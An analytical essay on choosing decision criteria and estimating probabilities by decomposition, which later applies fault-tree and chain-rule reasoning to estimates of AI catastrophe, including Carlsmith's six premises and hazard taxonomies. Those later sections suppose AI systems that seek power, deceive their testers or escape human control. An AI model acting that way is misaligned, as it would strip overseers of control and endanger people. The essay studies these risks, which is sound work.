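Effects that have no price are especially easy to overlook. In *Systems Analysis and the Political Process*, Schlesinger (1967) observed that analysts can usually express costs in money, but that putting a money value on many benefits requires rather arbitrary judgements. A study that begins by comparing costs and benefits may therefore end as a crude comparison of costs. A reader has reason to suspect this if the study recommends the cheapest option and mentions benefits only in its introduction.

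### Uncertainty and time

Some studies give a single figure for each cost and result, as if it were certain. Hitch (1960), in *Uncertainties in Operations Research*, reported that early estimates of the production costs of new military equipment were typically too low by a factor of two to twenty. He also said that the record showed no correlation between the confidence of predictions and their accuracy.

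Using averages instead of best guesses does not always help. Hitch compared two systems. One has a 50% chance of killing the enemy twice over and a 50% chance of doing nothing, while the other is certain to kill the enemy once. Both have the same average result, but killing the enemy a second time adds nothing. Averaging a physical quantity, such as targets destroyed, hides this difference unless each additional unit is worth as much as the one before.

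Hitch was also wary of planning only for the worst case. He thought this could be outrageously conservative when the uncertainty came from nature, which is not trying to do harm. Against the Soviet Union it could be worse than conservative, because it ignored deterrence and both countries' interest in avoiding a nuclear war.

Hitch recommended looking for an option that would do reasonably well in every likely contingency, and trying to invent one if none existed. Analysts can also test an option under assumptions that favor its rival. If trucks are still cheaper than rail at the highest plausible fuel price, choosing between them doesn't require a better forecast of fuel prices. If the choice does depend on the forecast, it may be worth paying for more information. For example, Hitch said the best advice on two methods of guiding missiles might be to develop both a while longer.

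An intelligent opponent can make a ranking of single systems misleading even if all the figures are correct. *Optimum Allocation of Effort for Deterrence* distinguishes fixed missile bases, which are protected by their numbers, from weapons that an enemy has to search for. Suppose the same money buys 100 missile submarines or 90 mobile missiles on land. If the enemy puts all its search effort into one kind, it finds 80 per cent of that kind, and if it divides its effort equally, it finds 55 per cent of each. An analyst who ranked the two systems by cost would buy only submarines, and 20 would survive. If the country instead spent half the money on each kind, about 43 weapons would survive an equally divided search, and more would survive a search for only one kind.

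An analyst makes a similar error by adding up gains without considering when they will arrive. Suppose one project costs 100 and returns 130 after a year, while another costs 100 and returns 200 after ten years. The second has the larger total, but the firm could invest the return from the first for another nine years. At an interest rate of 3 per cent the second project is still better, with a present value of about 149, compared with 126 for the first. At 8 per cent the second is worth about 93, less than it costs, and the first is worth about 120. The ranking changes at about 5 per cent.

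An analyst can account for the timing of gains and costs by discounting future ones and trying several discount rates. Planners who cannot put a money value on results should at least show what each option would provide each year, since a bomber that will be the best in ten years may leave the country poorly defended until then.

### A sound criterion for the wrong problem

A criterion may have none of these faults and still not fit the decision. This often happens when analysts borrow a test from an earlier study. Critics of American missile defence, for example, have asked whether it is "cost-effective at the margin", meaning whether adding to the defence costs less than an enemy would spend to overcome the addition. Costlow (*A Curious Criterion*, 2022) accepts that costs matter but objects that critics apply this test only to missile defence and have largely lost sight of the strategic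 context.

Suppose an interceptor costs $30 million and the missile it can stop costs $10 million. If a rich opponent can keep building missiles, it can cancel each addition to the defence for a third of the price, and the test gives a good reason not to start. But if the opponent is poor, has five missiles and cannot build more, the defender needs to know whether the interceptors would prevent enough damage to justify their cost, which has little to do with the price of the missiles. Costlow argues one side of a long dispute, but he is right that the test should not settle every case.

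The analyst can catch this error by writing down who has to decide, what they can change and what they must take as given. For example, a criterion for choosing the best interceptor may be useless for deciding whether to buy any interceptors.

### Checking without the higher-level criterion

McKean's advice to keep a criterion consistent with the aims of the whole is open to the objection that analysts use a proxy because nobody can calculate what the whole organization wants. Watts reports that RAND's economists had admitted this difficulty in 1951.

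The objection is correct for some of the errors. Nobody can say that a defence budget is too small without judging what more defence would be worth. McKean (1961) accepted that each person's answer depends on the value they place on the results, their attitude to risk and the weight they give to spillovers. But an analyst can find many other errors without knowing the criterion for the whole.

Two parts of an organization may make choices that contradict each other. Suppose one safety office spends its last $50 million to save one life, while another turns down fifty projects that would each save one life for $1 million. Moving the $50 million to the second office would save 49 more lives. An analyst can see this without knowing what a life is worth, as long as the lives saved by each office count equally. The contradiction shows that something is wrong, but not how much the two offices should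 spend in total.

Another test is to imagine what would earn a perfect score. If doing that would be absurd, the criterion has left something out. McKean gives the example of an office judged by licences granted per dollar. Such an office could score very well by approving every application unread. Another of his examples is an office judged by letters per typist, which could raise its score by splitting each letter into three.

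A criterion that leads to an absurd result when taken to the extreme can still be usable. If travel time were the only criterion, a city should put a fire station on every corner. But Wilmington's analysts could use travel times to compare locations for a given number of stations, because none of the options came near that extreme. The analyst has to ask whether anyone guided by the criterion could move toward the absurd result.

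The analyst can also rank the options by several equally plausible criteria. If one option comes first every time, the client can choose it without deciding which criterion is best. If the ranking changes, the choice requires a judgement that can't be calculated. For example, convoy size made no difference to losses per convoy but a large difference to losses per ship, which was a good reason to ask what the convoys were for.

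Agreement among criteria is limited evidence that they are sound, because they may all leave out the same thing. For example, all three ratios in RAND's bombing study left out any strike after the first. A much broader criterion may not help either. RAND's course outline warns of goals that are too narrow, such as maximizing one feature of a weapon's performance, but also of goals that are "broad but empty".

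These tests cannot identify the best option, but Hitch did not think analysts should expect to find it. He thought they were doing well if they could show a client how to make a better decision than he otherwise would have. To do that, an analyst may need to know only that a change would help, and roughly how much.

The check also does little good if people apply it only to results they dislike. Schlesinger described how lower levels of government pick the data that support their position, and how higher levels may accept the analysis uncritically if they like its conclusions. An analyst can reduce this bias by looking for absurd extremes, variable ratios and wrong costs before working out which option the criterion selects.

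## What experiments show about judging a whole by its parts

An analyst who compares trucks with rail only has to find out which is cheaper. Overestimating both costs by 50% doesn't change the ranking. But someone who wants to know how many cars crash in a year, or how likely a dam is to fail, needs an accurate number. Accuracy is the criterion for such an estimate, so nobody has to argue about which criterion to use.

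Analysts who estimate a whole from its parts add the probabilities of alternatives, such as the possible causes of a breakdown, and multiply factors, such as the number of drivers and the number of accidents per driver. In psychologists' experiments, people who work from a list of alternatives tend to give too little weight to whatever the list leaves out. People who multiply factors sometimes do much better than people who guess the whole directly, and sometimes much worse.

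### Causes missing from a list

Engineers estimate how often a system will fail by using a fault tree, a diagram in which each branch is one kind of thing that could go wrong. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people allow for missing branches, using a tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, and a last one for "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. One group saw the full tree, and two groups saw trees without three of the named branches. Everyone was told that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

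If the students had fully allowed for the missing branches, they would have added the share of those causes to "all other problems". The researchers also gave one of the shorter trees to car mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the number of failures per 100 that each group put under "all other problems".

| Who saw the shorter tree | Missing branches | "All other" with the full tree | "All other" if people had allowed for the missing branches | Actual "all other" |
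|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8 | 46.8 | 14.0 |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8 | 61.1 | 22.7 |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0 | 44.1 | 21.5 |

The 29 students should have moved 39 failures to "all other problems", but they moved about 6. They gave the rest to the branches they could still see, so the battery's share rose from 26 to 43. Slovic and colleagues thought the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. But the mechanics moved about 41 per cent of what they should have, compared with 16 per cent for the students who saw the same tree. Experience may have helped, but the groups were too small to be sure, with only 13 mechanics seeing the full tree.

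Omitting causes from the tree distorted the share of starting failures that people assigned to each cause. In a second study, people who saw a shorter tree also judged starting failures to be less likely overall.

These experiments show that people gave inconsistent answers to the same question, but not which answers were right, because nobody counted real breakdowns. The students who saw the full tree may have overestimated mischief simply because it had its own branch. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people thought a branch more important when it was split in two.

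Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people assign too little probability to the "all other" branch of a fault tree. People may not think of the missing causes (availability), may be unsure which problems belong under which heading (ambiguity), or may trust whoever drew the tree to have left out only rare causes (credibility). An analyst would address the first by prompting people for more causes, the second by writing clearer headings, and the third by explaining how the list was made.

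### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). In ordinary probability theory, an event has the same probability however anyone describes it. Tversky and Koehler attached judged probabilities to descriptions instead. Each description has some amount of support, which is roughly the strength of the evidence for it that a person has in mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

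P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is support. Tversky and Koehler assumed that naming the possibilities inside a description, which they called unpacking, generally increases its support. "Fuel, ignition or mischief" would then have more support than "something else", even if both cover the same faults.

In a hypothetical example, a car has three possible faults, each with a support of 2 when named. When a person weighs one fault against "something else", the other two together have a support of only 3. The person gives the named fault a probability of 2/5, or 40 per cent, and "something else" 60 per cent. These add up to 100 per cent, but if three people each judge a different fault this way, their probabilities for the named faults add up to 120 per cent. If a person instead weighs one fault against the other two by name, its probability falls to 2/6, or 33 per cent.

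*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested these predictions on doctors and medical students. In one experiment, 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford read about a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Half estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions. The first group gave "none of the above" an average of 50 per cent. The second group gave the same possibilities, now divided into the three added conditions and "none of the above", a total of 69 per cent. The second group also gave gastroenteritis 16 per cent, compared with 31 per cent in the first group.

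At Tel Aviv University, 52 expert physicians read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician judged the probability of one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, die later but within a year, live for one to ten years, or live for more than ten years. The average answers were 14, 26, 55 and 69 per cent, which add up to 164 per cent. All four were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature. The excess disappeared when there were only two possibilities. In Toronto, 149 medical students judged either the same patient's chance of surviving his hospital stay or his chance of dying during it, and the averages were 78 and 21 per cent.

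A doctor might reasonably take the question as a hint that the outcome is likely. Redelmeier and colleagues accepted that this could contribute to the effect, but noted that it also appeared when people knew the possibility they were judging had been picked at random. In one test, people took the last digit of their telephone number and estimated the percentage of couples with that many children. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100 per cent.

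Listing more possibilities can also affect decisions. Another 148 medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache and said whether they would order a scan of her head. Both versions of the description said that many diagnoses were possible. When the description named only sinusitis, 20 per cent said they would order the scan. When it also named four others, including an infection inside the skull, 32 per cent did.

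Lengthening a list can therefore make judgments more or less accurate. Adding the ignition system to a list of car faults reminds people of a real cause they would otherwise neglect. But the physicians overestimated the likelihood of every outcome they judged by itself, and an analyst who divides only one branch into many small ones can overestimate that branch in the same way.

### Very uncertain quantities

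Most evidence that decomposition can improve accuracy comes from problems in which people multiply their estimates of the parts. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) recruited 280 people through advertisements in the University of Oregon's daily newspaper and asked them to estimate ten quantities. They randomly assigned people either to estimate each quantity directly or to estimate its factors and combine them. They measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the correct answer by the smaller, so if the correct answer is 100, estimates of 50 and 200 both have an error of 2.

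| Quantity | Correct answer | Error of direct estimates | Error of estimates by parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US (square miles) | 3,540,940 | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
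| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Decomposition reduced the error for five of the six large quantities and increased it for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong described the improvement for the large quantities as about twentyfold, but they got this figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a median improvement of about fourfold. Chance could explain the differences for shoes, trousers and *TV Guide*.

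They found a similar pattern when they went back to an experiment that MacGregor and two colleagues had published in 1988. For six large quantities on which people's guesses varied widely, direct estimates were wrong by a factor of about 99, while estimates built up from parts were wrong by a factor of 3. For five smaller quantities on which people mostly agreed, estimating by parts increased the error slightly, from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3.

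MacGregor and Armstrong thought that decomposition helps with large numbers because people have little feeling for them. For example, in 1975 Armstrong and two colleagues reported that a Philadelphia radio station had received 66.5 billion cards saying "Carefree Sugarless Gum", when the correct figure was 66.5 million. The misprint amounted to about 300 cards for every American, but Armstrong and his colleagues missed it in proofreading, and other researchers cited it without question.

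The number of digits cannot be the whole explanation, because it depends on the unit. The distance from New York to San Francisco is a much larger number in inches than in miles. MacGregor and Armstrong also changed their definition of a large number, from more than seven digits in the old data to seven or more in the new. By the first definition, the area of the United States was not a large number, yet it showed one of the biggest gains.

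Other experiments were less encouraging. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin found little or no benefit from decomposition in *Divide and Conquer?* (1993), although participants said the parts were easier to estimate than the whole.

### Why the results differ

Decomposition works best when people know the parts much better than the whole, as they did with world wheat production. When people estimated production directly, the 75th-percentile estimate was about 2,000 times the 25th. That ratio fell to about 8 among people who estimated the parts. People can also use a part they know well to catch a bad guess about the whole. If someone guesses that Americans have 500,000 car accidents a year, dividing by about 170 million drivers gives one accident per driver every 340 years, which few drivers would believe.

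The opposite happened with the number of Argentine immigrants. The middle half of the direct estimates ran from about 2,000 to 20,000, and the correct answer was 2,800. Among people who used decomposition, that range was about 4,000 to 550,000. People's estimates of each part varied as much as their direct estimates of the whole. The calculation also began with the US population, a much larger number that people who guessed directly never had to handle, and the median estimate of it was wrong by a factor of about 2.

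MacGregor and Armstrong advise comparing how widely people's answers vary under direct estimation and decomposition, and keeping the direct estimates if they vary less. This is risky because people can agree on a wrong answer. For car accidents, the middle half of the direct estimates ran from 100,000 to 1.5 million, a narrower range than decomposition produced but far below the correct figure of 24.1 million. Following this advice would have meant rejecting decomposition in the case where it helped most. Decomposition's reported error of 1.9 looks too low, since the spread of the answers implies an average of at least 2.7, but that is still far better than the 93 for direct estimates.

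In forecasting from past data, the benefit of working in parts also depends on conditions. In *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum split series such as airline revenues and highway safety records into parts that different forces drive, and forecast each part separately. This reduced the typical error by more than half for the nine series that wholly or partly met their conditions for decomposing, but made little difference for the three that did not.

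Whether the errors cancel matters as much as their size. If one factor is 20 per cent too high and another about 17 per cent too low, their product is almost exactly right. If both are 20 per cent too high, the product is 44 per cent too high, since 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44.

When a quantity has several factors, whether decomposition beats a direct guess can depend on whether the errors in the factors are independent. Suppose people who guess the quantity directly are typically wrong by a factor of 10, while people who estimate its three factors are typically wrong by a factor of 3 on each. If the three errors are independent, some will offset each other, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 6.7 (3 to the power of √3), which is better than the direct guess. If all three errors run in the same direction, the product will be wrong by a factor of 27, which is much worse, even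 though people estimate each factor just as accurately. Errors run together when they have a common cause, such as one optimistic engineer who estimates every part. The same can happen when researchers multiply the probabilities of the stages of an AI catastrophe.

An error in one estimate also affects a sum less than a product. According to the students, mischief caused about 5 of every 100 starting failures, so doubling that estimate would raise the total by only 5 per cent. Doubling any factor in a product doubles the answer. However, a list of causes omits any that its author didn't think of, while multiplying the number of drivers by the average number of accidents per driver covers every accident.

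Some of the causes people miss involve two parts at once. Slovic and colleagues cite the DC-10 airliner, which failed in several early flights because its designers had not realized that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. One engineer could have listed every fault in the cargo compartment, and another every fault in the controls, without either noticing the connection.

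### How to estimate by parts

The analyst should first ask for a direct estimate of the whole, to compare with the estimate built from the parts. The analyst should look up any part with a published value, such as a country's population, rather than estimate it. If the two estimates of the whole differ widely, the analyst should look for the part responsible. In a 1991 experiment mentioned by MacGregor and Armstrong, people who had estimated a quantity by two methods tended instead to settle on a figure in between. A compromise between a good estimate and one that is wrong by a factor of 93 loses much of the accuracy gained by decomposition.

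When the parts are alternatives, Redelmeier and colleagues advise breaking up broad categories and comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. An analyst who divides battery faults into five kinds should divide fuel faults as finely, and should ask people for examples of "all other problems" before they estimate that category. Asking how many cases out of 100 may also help, because Tversky and Koehler found that people inflate the total less when they judge frequencies than when they judge probabilities. It will not solve the problem, since the students with the shorter fault trees were already estimating cases out of 100. A better check on the list is to count how many past failures had causes that it does not name.

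When the parts are factors, the analyst should ask what would make each estimate too high, and whether it would also make the others too high. Giving the parts to different people helps only if those people rely on different information.

People who break an estimate into parts still need to give wide ranges. In MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment, people who estimated directly expected 39 per cent of their answers to be within 10 per cent of the truth, but only 11 per cent were. People who used decomposition expected 33 per cent and achieved 9 per cent, so they were slightly less overconfident only because they expected less. Experts can be overconfident too. Two researchers asked seven internationally known engineers how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer gave a range that he thought had an even chance of containing the answer, but none of the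 ranges contained it.

An analyst can check the total against how often similar systems have failed. About one new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir first fills, according to Slovic and colleagues. If an engineer lists the causes of failure, adds up their chances and gets one in 100,000, the new dam would have to be more than 300 times as safe as the average one. Unless the engineer can explain why it would be so much safer, the list probably leaves out some causes.

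## Dividing AI catastrophe into parts

Researchers have divided AI catastrophe into successive stages. The analyst then multiplies the stages' probabilities, much as people estimated car accidents from the number of drivers. The result is wrong if the analyst misses connections between stages or routes that skip one. Researchers have also divided AI catastrophe into separate hazards. In that case the analyst adds their probabilities, as an engineer does with the branches of a fault tree, but the total is wrong if the hazards overlap or are catastrophic only in combination.

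### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), then working at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how likely people were to lose control of AI systems by 2070. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, he divided one path to catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability.

Carlsmith was concerned with systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with power over people. He called them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. He used "existential catastrophe" for an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have.

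| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if all earlier premises are true | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
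| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith allowed a 20 per cent chance that incentives would be weak, mainly because collections of specialized systems might do the same work. He put the chance that safe systems would be hard to build at only 40 per cent, partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems unless a system deceived its testers. He also expected smaller failures to give some warning before one that caused a trillion dollars of damage. He thought the world might still recover at that point, because a trillion dollars is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of a permanent loss of human control.

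In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. The note gives only the new total, so a reader cannot tell which premises he had changed his mind about. The total would reach 10 per cent if he had lost confidence in the world's ability to recover from a disaster and raised only the fifth premise, from 40 to 78 per cent. It would also reach 10 per cent if he had become slightly more worried about almost everything and raised the first five premises to 75, 85, 50, 70 and 48 per cent.

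Carlsmith asked readers not to put much weight on his numbers. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the combined probability ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. If all six premises were equally probable, 46 per cent for each would give a combined probability of about 1 per cent, and 86 per cent for each would give about 40 per cent. Two people who disagree moderately about every premise can therefore differ by a factor of 40 about the probability of catastrophe.

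The division lets readers substitute their own figures, as Carlsmith encouraged. Someone who is certain that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 can replace the 65 per cent with 100, which raises the overall probability of catastrophe to 7.9 per cent.

### When multiplying is exact

In 1,000 possible futures that match Carlsmith's figures, APS systems are feasible in 650, and 520 of those also have strong incentives to build them. In 208 of those, safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones. About 135 of the 208 include a trillion-dollar disaster, about 54 of the 135 end with humanity losing power, and about 51 of the 54 are existential catastrophes. Each of Carlsmith's percentages applies only to the futures that meet all the earlier conditions.

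This is the chain rule of probability. For three events it is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

where the bar means "given that". The rule is always exact, whether or not the events affect each other. An analyst makes an error by using the overall probability of B in place of its probability given A.

The error can be very large when a hidden factor affects every stage. Suppose the factor is how hard advanced AI is to control, and an event has six stages. There is an even chance that control is hard, in which case each stage is 90 per cent likely, or easy, in which case each is 10 per cent likely. Once the factor is known, the stages are independent. The true probability of all six is

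½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.27

An analyst who considers each stage separately will give it the average probability, 50 per cent. Multiplying the six probabilities together gives about 1.6 per cent, which is 17 times too low.

The chain rule gives the right answer if the analyst revises the probability of each stage to reflect that the earlier ones happened. The first stage is initially 50 per cent likely. If it happens, control is probably hard, because the first stage is nine times as likely when control is hard as when it is not. The second stage is then 82 per cent likely, the third 89 per cent, and each later stage about 90 per cent. Multiplying these figures gives 27 per cent again.

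Carlsmith made each probability conditional on the earlier premises instead of multiplying averages. He said that a trillion-dollar failure became much more likely once he assumed strong incentives and a serious problem with building safe systems. But he acknowledged that people may find it hard to imagine fully how their views would change if the earlier premises were true. Readers cannot tell from his figures whether he adjusted them enough.

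A hidden factor can also make the product too high. If AI is visibly hard to control, governments may become more cautious about letting companies deploy it. Suppose one of two stages is 90 per cent likely and the other 10 per cent, and each is equally likely to be the 90 per cent one. The probability of both is 9 per cent, but multiplying their average probabilities gives 25 per cent. The analyst therefore can't correct an estimate just by raising it, and has to work out how each stage would affect the next.

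### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, used the name "multiple stage fallacy" for a group of errors that make an event look too unlikely. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's account and replies to it.

Yudkowsky thought people often multiply unconditional probabilities, and that even those who know to condition each stage on the earlier ones adjust too little, because people change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one. He also thought people overlook other ways of reaching the same result. They prefer middling probabilities too, he thought, so an author can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough stages. Someone who never goes above 80 per cent for any stage will give an event with six stages at most a 26 per cent chance. With twelve stages the limit is 7 per cent, and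 with 24 it is 0.5 per cent.

Yudkowsky's example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination in 2016. Yudkowsky suspected that when Silver considered the last months of the contest, he was still imagining Trump as he was at the start, not a candidate who had kept winning until March. Trump won the nomination, which is some evidence against the forecast, but unlikely things sometimes happen, so a single case cannot show how often the method fails.

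Yudkowsky also criticized Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that people frozen after death could be revived. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, and that he had considered other routes but found none likely enough to matter. For instance, he gave physical revival of the frozen body less than a 0.1 per cent chance. He had also wanted cryonics to work. But he conceded that it was hard to imagine all the earlier stages having happened. His first version also had many "other" categories, which together gave a 75 per cent chance of failure.

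Kaufman defended the method by pointing to businesses that estimate how many customers will complete each step leading to a sale. He said these estimates do fairly well, and much better than guessing the final share directly. The example is weaker support for dividing AI catastrophe, because businesses can correct their estimates by counting the customers who reach each step, and no one can make a similar count of civilizations that have built APS systems and then lost control of them.

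Carlsmith replied that refusing to divide the question has its own danger. If a catastrophe requires several things to happen, a direct estimate of its probability still depends on all of them, but the person making it may not notice. Someone who says "30 per cent" may never have asked whether companies would deploy a system they did not trust. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he accepted that multiple stages raise questions of bias, but did not think that giving up the division would solve them.

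Carlsmith tried to check for this bias by reducing the six premises to three. He kept 65 per cent for the feasibility of APS systems, and gave 35 per cent to safe ones being much harder to build and 20 per cent to the unsafe ones then causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6 per cent, close to his original figure. In the six-premise version, the corresponding figures for the last two were 32 and 25 per cent, so he had raised one and lowered the other. He did not think the check did much to remove the bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises.

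Others can draw the boundaries differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes the claim that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Carlsmith's definition instead requires a system to understand what gaining power would achieve. A system could have either kind of knowledge without the other, so evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the other.

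### Routes that skip a stage

Multiplying the probabilities Carlsmith assigned to his six premises gives the probability that all six are true. Power-seeking AI could still cause a catastrophe if one of them were false. He mentioned that scientists might build APS systems out of curiosity, that someone might deploy one by accident, or that a system without all three properties might seek power. He thought he might add a percentage point or two for such cases.

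An analyst can estimate the risk from an extra route by multiplying the probability of reaching and skipping a stage by the chance of catastrophe in that case. On Carlsmith's figures, there is a 13 per cent chance that APS systems are feasible but incentives to build them are weak. If 3 per cent of those cases led to catastrophe anyway, the route would add only 0.4 percentage points. A route that skips the third premise may matter more. There is a 31 per cent chance that the first two premises are true but safe systems are not much harder to build. Careless developers might still deploy unsafe ones, and if this led to catastrophe in 10 per cent of cases, it would add about 3 percentage points to the original 5 per cent.

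Some critics thought the six stages pushed the estimate down from the start. Commenting on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger objected that a 5 per cent chance of disaster by 2070 implies about 95 per cent confidence that there will be none, which he found far too confident. None of Carlsmith's first five probabilities is above 80 per cent, so a reader can agree with each of them without noticing how confident the resulting forecast is.

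Eli Lifland made a related objection in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Carlsmith asked what would have to go wrong to produce a catastrophe, and Lifland thought this framing might lead people to underestimate the risk. He preferred to ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe was extremely unlikely. He compared this with the view of Nate Soares, another critic, that it might be more natural to see the risk as a set of alternative routes to disaster.

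This choice can greatly change the estimate. Suppose someone gives each of six steps a 50 per cent chance and treats them as independent. The probability of catastrophe is 1.6 per cent if catastrophe requires all six steps, but 98.4 per cent if safety requires all six. Carlsmith restated his argument in positive terms and still found about a 95 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. This does not answer Lifland's objection, because he negated the same premises, so the failure of any one of them was still enough for safety.

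*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that listing many routes to an outcome can exaggerate its risk, just as listing many stages can understate it. Ten independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each give a total of about 40 per cent, but if the ten always happened together or not at all, the total would be 5 per cent. An analyst who lists routes or stages has to ask how far they depend on the same conditions.

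### Dividing by hazard

Carlsmith's estimate covers only AI systems that seek power. It leaves out, for example, people who use AI to do harm, so an analyst studying AI catastrophe as a whole needs a list of hazards.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, divide the hazards into four categories by cause:

- **Malicious use:** someone intends the harm, such as a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen.
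- **AI race:** competition leads countries or companies to deploy unsafe systems, or to hand over control to them.
- **Organizational risks:** accidents happen in the organizations that build and use AI, such as the leak of a dangerous model.
- **Rogue AIs:** people lose control of systems more intelligent than they are.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides AI risks into three categories. Malicious use covers criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks cover effects on jobs and human autonomy. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes systemic risks as broader harms to society from widespread use.

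The two lists classify some of the same harms differently. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss mass unemployment under the AI race, because competition drives companies to automate. Bengio and colleagues put effects on jobs under systemic risks and do not include competition among their eight risks. Their list also has a wider purpose and includes fraud and blackmail, which do serious harm without threatening civilization, so adding up the probabilities of all eight would not give the probability of catastrophe.

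Even a list made up only of catastrophes can be hard to add up, because one event can belong to several categories. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a company in a race might spend less on information security, so that one of its AI systems leaks and someone uses it to do harm. If this led to a pandemic, the event would belong under the AI race, organizational risks and malicious use. Suppose a separate team estimates each of these risks, and the event has a 3 per cent chance of happening. It adds 9 percentage points to the total if all three teams count it, and nothing if each team leaves it to the others.

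A rule for assigning events can prevent both mistakes. For example, the analyst might classify every event by its most immediate cause, which would put this pandemic under malicious use. The total would then be right, but the figure for organizational risks would no longer show how much harm better security could prevent. The analyst needs one set of figures that counts each event once, to find the total, and another that may count an event under every measure that could have prevented it, to choose what to do.

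The AI race creates a further difficulty because it changes the probabilities of the other hazards. Suppose malicious use, accidents and rogue AI would each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if developers took their time, and a 4 per cent chance if they raced. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 5.9 per cent without a race and 11.5 per cent with one. A team that tested only for rogue behaviour might never learn that slowing the race would reduce all three risks.

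A company's decision about information security changes what a team working against bioterrorism has to defend against, just as the choice of bomber bases changed the cost of warning in RAND's work. By Enthoven and Rowen's reasoning, someone responsible for both information security and defense against bioterrorism should help make that decision.

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that some hazards exclude each other. For example, a permanent human dictatorship and a permanent AI takeover cannot both occur, so an analyst can add their probabilities to get the exact probability that one of them does. But they can still share a cause, because a system that could help a dictator control a country might also be able to escape the dictator's control.

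### A limit for each hazard

Suppose four teams each assess a different hazard from an AI model, and a regulator allows a company to release the model if no team finds more than a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe from its hazard. All four find exactly 2 per cent, so the regulator approves the model.

| How the four hazards are related | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 8% |
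| They are independent | 1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8% |
| They always happen together | 2% |

If the public would accept no more than a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, the regulator has made the wrong decision unless the hazards overlap a great deal. Each team applied the limit correctly, but nobody was responsible for checking the total.

The total risk allowed under a limit for each hazard also depends on how finely the regulator divides the hazards. With eight independent hazards at 2 per cent each, the total could be nearly 15 per cent. A company could take advantage of this by splitting a hazard that exceeds the limit. If cyberattacks had a 3 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, attacks on power grids and attacks on banks might have 1.5 per cent each, and both would pass. A regulator that sets a limit for each hazard therefore also has to fix the list of hazards, and work out the limits from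 the total risk it will accept.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

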